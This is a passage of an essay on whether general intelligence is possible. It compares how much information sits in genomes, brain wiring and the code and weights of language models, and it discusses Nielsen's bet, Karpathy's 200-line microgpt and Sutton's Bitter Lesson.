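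Superintelligence in Hoel's own sense wouldn't require perfection, since an adult can outdo a child at nearly everything without playing perfect Go. One reader similarly commented on the essay that the theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader added that there may be a limit beyond which every improvement makes something else worse, but that humans could be a long way from it. The comparison with organisms is also weaker for software. An orca can't shrink to the size of a bacterium when it needs to multiply, but a computer can run a Go program and then a poker program.

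### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, or SAI. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new.

This goal is more demanding than most versions of AGI. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can, and an SAI could do that once it had learned the tasks. LeCun's idea of intelligence also involves a kind of generality. The Decoder reports that in 2026 he quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

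Whether humans count as "general" therefore depends mostly on what the word means. If it means "able to do every possible task", nothing is general. Defenders of the term quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* instead treat humans as standard examples of general intelligence and see no need for an exact boundary. In this sense humans are general and a pocket calculator is not, however good it is at arithmetic.

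Changing the name doesn't remove the need to decide which tasks matter. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and Go in ten, while another takes five hours for each. If the games count equally, the second is faster, with an average of 5 hours against 5.5. If chess counts three times as much as Go, the first is faster, with a weighted average of 3.25 hours against 5. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but they leave utility undefined and say that its exact definition hardly affects their argument. The definition does affect their measure, because changing it can change which of two systems counts as more intelligent.

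LeCun and his co-authors should stop citing the theorem as a reason to think AGI is infeasible. They can still say that every learner has a bias and that limited resources force some trade-offs. Hassabis can still cite his examples of what people have achieved, but he should not argue that a system able to compute anything can therefore learn anything.

Even then, they could disagree about how widely one system can learn with realistic amounts of data and energy. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that generalising intelligence may simply be very hard. It says that people working with computers or in organisations come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, but still have blind spots.

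Another disagreement is about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues favour systems that predict how a compact description of the world will change, and they distrust models that generate one token at a time, because errors accumulate. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only about one answer in 23,000 would reach 1,000 tokens without a mistake. But that calculation applies only if the model never corrects an error. The No-Free-Lunch theorem gives no reason to prefer either design, since the two would perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

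## How long the recipe is in brains and in trained networks

Human brains and large language models are the best examples so far of systems that learn about many subjects. Each develops from a much smaller recipe. The genome is the recipe for an adult brain's wiring, and the training code is the recipe for the adjustable numbers in a trained language model. Researchers can estimate the lengths of all four in bits.

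### The genome and the wiring

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen estimates the length of the brain's recipe from the differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. DNA has four letters, so each one holds two bits. About 125 million of the roughly 3 billion letters differ, which comes to 250 million bits. Nobody knows how many of these affect the brain, so Nielsen assumes that half do. That leaves 125 million bits, about as much information as a text 30 times the length of the King James Bible. He allows ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections and gets about 70 quadrillion bits for the wiring, more than 500 million times as much as for the recipe.

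*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) presents nearly complete genomes of six ape species, including repetitive stretches that earlier comparisons left out. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another. Humans and chimpanzees differ by about 1.2% in single-letter changes, or by 13.3% to 14.9% if every letter in the gaps counts too, according to *Human and Chimpanzee* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025). With a 15% difference, Nielsen's method gives 450 million bits for the brain instead of 125 million, but a description of the brain's wiring is still more than 150 million times longer.

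The 15% figure overstates the information because many of the gaps are repeats. A thousand copies of a 36-letter sequence take 72,000 bits written out in full, but the sequence and the number 1,000 take fewer than 100. The measure that gives 15% also shows chimpanzees differing from each other by up to 8.8% and gorillas by up to 13.8%, though two gorillas presumably don't need very different recipes for a brain. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* lines up 20 complete human and ape sequences to separate the differences between species from those between individuals.

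Nielsen's method also leaves out the positions of the changed letters, because two bits identify only the new letter. If 1.2% of 3 billion letters had changed at random places, recording the places would take about 280 million bits, and the new letters nearly 60 million more. The single-letter changes alone would then need more bits than Nielsen allowed for all the differences. These counts don't show how many of the differences matter. According to Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?*, most of the differences lie in DNA that does not code for proteins, though some of that DNA switches genes on and off, and a small change there can have large effects.

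A more basic problem is that the difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes describes only an upgrade. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in that upgrade, but anyone building a brain from nothing would also need the DNA the two species share. The whole genome is a safer upper limit. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives its length as 3.2 billion letters, or 6.4 billion bits, which would fit on two compact discs.

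Other estimates use the whole genome. *Lost in translation* compares it with a very low estimate of the wiring, one bit per connection. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compare the genome with the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

| Estimate | Recipe in bits | Wiring in bits | Wiring divided by recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | 1.25 × 10⁸, for half the human–chimpanzee difference | 7 × 10¹⁶ | About 560 million |
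| Shuvaev and colleagues | About 10⁹ | At least 10¹⁵, for the cortex alone | 100,000 to a million |
| *Lost in translation* | 6 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ | About 17,000 |

The ratios differ enormously because each estimate counts different things, but by every estimate the genome is far too short to list the brain's connections. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's working structure can't be the same in everyone. Whatever the genome doesn't specify has to come from chance during growth or from experience.

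### The genomic bottleneck

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, so it could store the whole table. The human genome is only about 30 times longer, but the human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, so the genome has to contain rules for wiring instead of a table. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

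Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. He argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than produced by clever learning. Spiders can hunt at birth, and colts can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. Zador thinks the bottleneck may help, because a short genome has room only for wiring rules that work in many situations, much as a penalty on complexity keeps a statistical model from fitting noise.

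Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this idea with artificial networks. They trained a large network on a task for a short time, then trained a much smaller one to reproduce its connections. The small network received the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. They used these outputs to rewire the large network, trained it a little more and repeated the process. Finally, they tested the large network with the connections generated by the small one, without further training.

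| Task | Numbers in the large network | Compression | Correct at "birth" | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photos in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A random guess would be right 10% of the time. On the video game BeamRider, initial performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

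The results for new tasks were mixed. A recipe for recognising digits slightly slowed a network that then had to learn to recognise clothing. The recipe for photos helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying every connection would have, with 92 times fewer parameters. In the photo experiment, the compressed networks started ahead but did not learn any faster from there. The recipes therefore mostly stored skills, and sometimes useful features of images, but not a better way of learning. This fits Zador's view of animals, but offers less support for the hope that the genome is short because it contains one general learning rule.

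A more recent experiment shows how strongly compression depends on the task. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to report whether the number of 1s among the last n digits was odd, for every n up to 40. Each network was a chain of identical modules, with one added for each larger n. With 80 neurons per module, there are about 243,000 connections between modules, and a generator with roughly 3,000 adjustable numbers could produce them all. Networks with small modules also withstood random damage better when the generator had wired them. But this task is extremely repetitive, since the answer for n + 1 digits follows from the answer for n and one more digit. A brain's tasks are less uniform, and nobody has yet compressed a network by a factor close to the ratio between the size of the cortex and that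 of the genome.

### Rewired ferrets and inborn regions

The best-known evidence for a general learning rule in the brain comes from an experiment on newborn ferrets, published in 2000. Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from the ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. In the visual cortex, small columns of neurons respond to lines at particular angles, and neighbouring columns form an orderly map. Nielsen reports that similar columns and a similar but messier map developed in the rewired auditory cortex. The ferrets also learned to respond differently to lights from different directions.

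The experiment shows that a region meant for sound can organise itself around signals from the eyes. The tests covered only very crude aspects of vision, so they don't establish that the ferrets saw well. Both regions belong to the cortex, so the result leaves open whether the rest of the brain learns the same way. The messier map could be a sign that the two regions differ from birth.

Other evidence points to inborn specialisation. Zador notes that babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight. People who lose the fusiform face area, a small region of cortex, have lasting trouble with faces, which would be surprising if any other piece of cortex could take over its job. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that newly hatched turtles head for the sea and that humans recognise face-like shapes in the womb.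 Nielsen mentions behaviours found in every culture, such as music, dance and the use of pronouns. These are weaker evidence, since people everywhere may invent pronouns because they need to refer to each other.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps seems to be inborn, but each map depends on where the rat has been. Zador describes this as an innate scaffolding that learning fills in. A genome has room for a shared learning rule and a lot of scaffolding. If 500 specialised regions needed a million bits each, they would take up less than a tenth of the genome. A recipe for the human brain, with Minsky's hundreds of parts, could therefore be much shorter than a description of its wiring, but is unlikely to be only a few lines long.

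### A language model in 200 lines

Language models can have much shorter recipes. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a 200-line Python program that trains a small language model and then runs it. The program, which Karpathy describes in *microgpt*, reads people's names, learns to predict the next letter and then makes up names such as "kamon" and "vialan". The model has 4,192 adjustable numbers, and the program needs no additional libraries and takes about a minute on his laptop. In a note at the top of the code, Karpathy calls the file the complete algorithm and describes everything else as "just efficiency".

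The program is about 9,250 characters long, or 74,000 bits. It trains on only 1,000 names, which take up about 34,000 more. Its random choices all follow from a fixed starting number, so the program and those names completely describe the trained network in about 108,000 bits. That is less than half the roughly 268,000 bits needed to list the network's 4,192 numbers, which Python stores in 64 bits each.

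According to Karpathy, large language models have the same core algorithm but hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, and they train on trillions of tokens. Companies don't generally publish how long their code is. Suppose that all of it, with the supporting software, came to ten million lines of 40 characters. For a brain's training data, suppose that each of the roughly two million nerve fibres from the eyes carried ten bits a second during the waking hours of twenty years. The lengths are then roughly as follows:

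| | Human brain | Microgpt | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 6 × 10⁹ bits | 7 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁹, on the guess above |
| Product, as a plain list | 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁵ | 8 × 10¹², for 500 billion numbers of 16 bits |
| Training data | 8 × 10¹⁵, from the eyes alone | 3 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁴, for ten trillion tokens |

The large model's numbers take up about 2,500 times as many bits as its code. Engineers can often store each number in four bits instead of sixteen, but the numbers still take up over 600 times as many bits as the code. Any information in the trained network beyond a few billion bits must have come from the data.

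### Nielsen's thousand lines

Nielsen bet that nobody would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence, by which he meant thinking at least as well as a human. If today's strongest systems meet that standard and only code counts toward the limit, he has probably lost. Karpathy says commercial models differ from his program in having more data, bigger networks, faster hardware, careful tuning and later stages of training. The first later stage uses the same algorithm on example conversations. The second, reinforcement learning, needs code to generate and score answers, but 800 lines should be enough for a bare version.

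Nobody has trained a leading model this way because it would take too long. Training time is roughly proportional to how many adjustable numbers the model has times how many tokens it trains on. At the speed of Karpathy's laptop, his program would need about 300 billion years to train the large model in the table. Salamon and colleagues asked about *efficient* algorithms, so the 200-line program doesn't settle their question. An efficient version also needs software that divides the work among thousands of processors, and much of that code is in libraries that a short program can call by name.

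Nielsen easily wins his bet if the adjustable numbers count as part of the recipe. A thousand lines like Karpathy's hold about 370,000 bits, and the large model's numbers take up more than 20 million times as many. He also bet that no easily described neural network could implement artificial intelligence. The design of a language model is easy to describe, but a network with that design can't do anything useful until training has set its numbers.

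Evidence from the brain gives little support to the idea of a thousand-line program. Even Nielsen's estimate of 125 million bits is over 300 times the length of such a program, and it covers only the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He allows that most of those bits may be minor adjustments.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known case for short, general methods in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but that methods based on search and learning overtook them as computers became faster. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded, in a line that Ebtekar and colleagues quote, that programs built around "how we think we think" do worse in the long run.

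In computer vision, for example, programmers once designed by hand the features that a program should look for in an image. Convolutional networks did much better with only a few built-in assumptions, such as that an object is the same object wherever it appears. Ebtekar and colleagues add that since Sutton's essay, these networks have largely given way to designs that assume even less. Karpathy's program also supports Sutton, since it is short and contains no grammar or spelling rules.

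One reply is that the human knowledge has moved from the code into the training data and settings. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from. Engineers then remove duplicates, filter the text for quality and decide how much of each subject to include. Later, people write example conversations and may also score the model's answers. The settings of the training algorithm also carry knowledge, because teams run many small experiments to find good ones and a mistake can waste millions of dollars. Patel and Han found that better data saved more computation than better model designs and training methods, which suggests that the choices about data matter a great deal.

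This reply weakens the inference from a short program to a short explanation of intelligence, because the program gets most of its ability from material that took people centuries to write. It doesn't refute Sutton, whose advice was about what engineers should write into their programs. The old programs contained researchers' theories of how people think, which are different from the record of what people think in a library of human writing.

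Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he doesn't regard them as the full success of his idea. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company to build agents that learn continually from their own experience instead of from people. They argue that because the world is so much more complex than any agent, an agent's knowledge will always be an approximation that needs updating. If they are right, engineers can't remove that need by building in more knowledge at the start.

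Zador's point that animals are born with so much built in is consistent with Sutton's argument. Evolution, rather than an engineer, produced their instincts through a long process of trial and selection, which is itself a general method that uses enormous resources.

### Cells, software and the search for a recipe

A genome needs a living cell to read it and, in mammals, a mother's body for the embryo to grow in. Python code similarly needs an interpreter, an operating system and a processor. Both lengths therefore depend on a reference machine, just as Kolmogorov complexity does. The two machines are very different, so the table doesn't show that Karpathy's program is 90,000 times simpler than a human genome in any absolute sense.

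Counting the machine that runs the recipe makes a big difference to the length of the short program. If a Python interpreter takes ten megabytes, it is over a thousand times as long as the program it runs. The machine probably matters less for the brain. Even if describing the cell's machinery took ten billion bits, that description and the genome together would be only about 1/6,000 as long as the lowest estimate for the brain's wiring.

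How much of the machine to count also depends on what it is for. The same Python interpreter can run a payroll, and yeast cells read DNA in much the same way as human cells, so neither the interpreter nor the cell's machinery for reading DNA contains much that is specific to intelligence. But leaving out a library written to speed up language models makes the recipe look shorter than it is.

A recipe's length is also a poor guide to how hard it was to find. Shuvaev and colleagues call evolution a slow and inefficient algorithm that succeeded by working on huge numbers of individuals in parallel over hundreds of millions of years. Karpathy spent about a decade simplifying language models to get one down to 200 lines of code, and he started from designs that other researchers had taken decades to develop. There are about 10²²⁰⁰⁰ possible files of that length, so nobody could have found his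 by trying them all.
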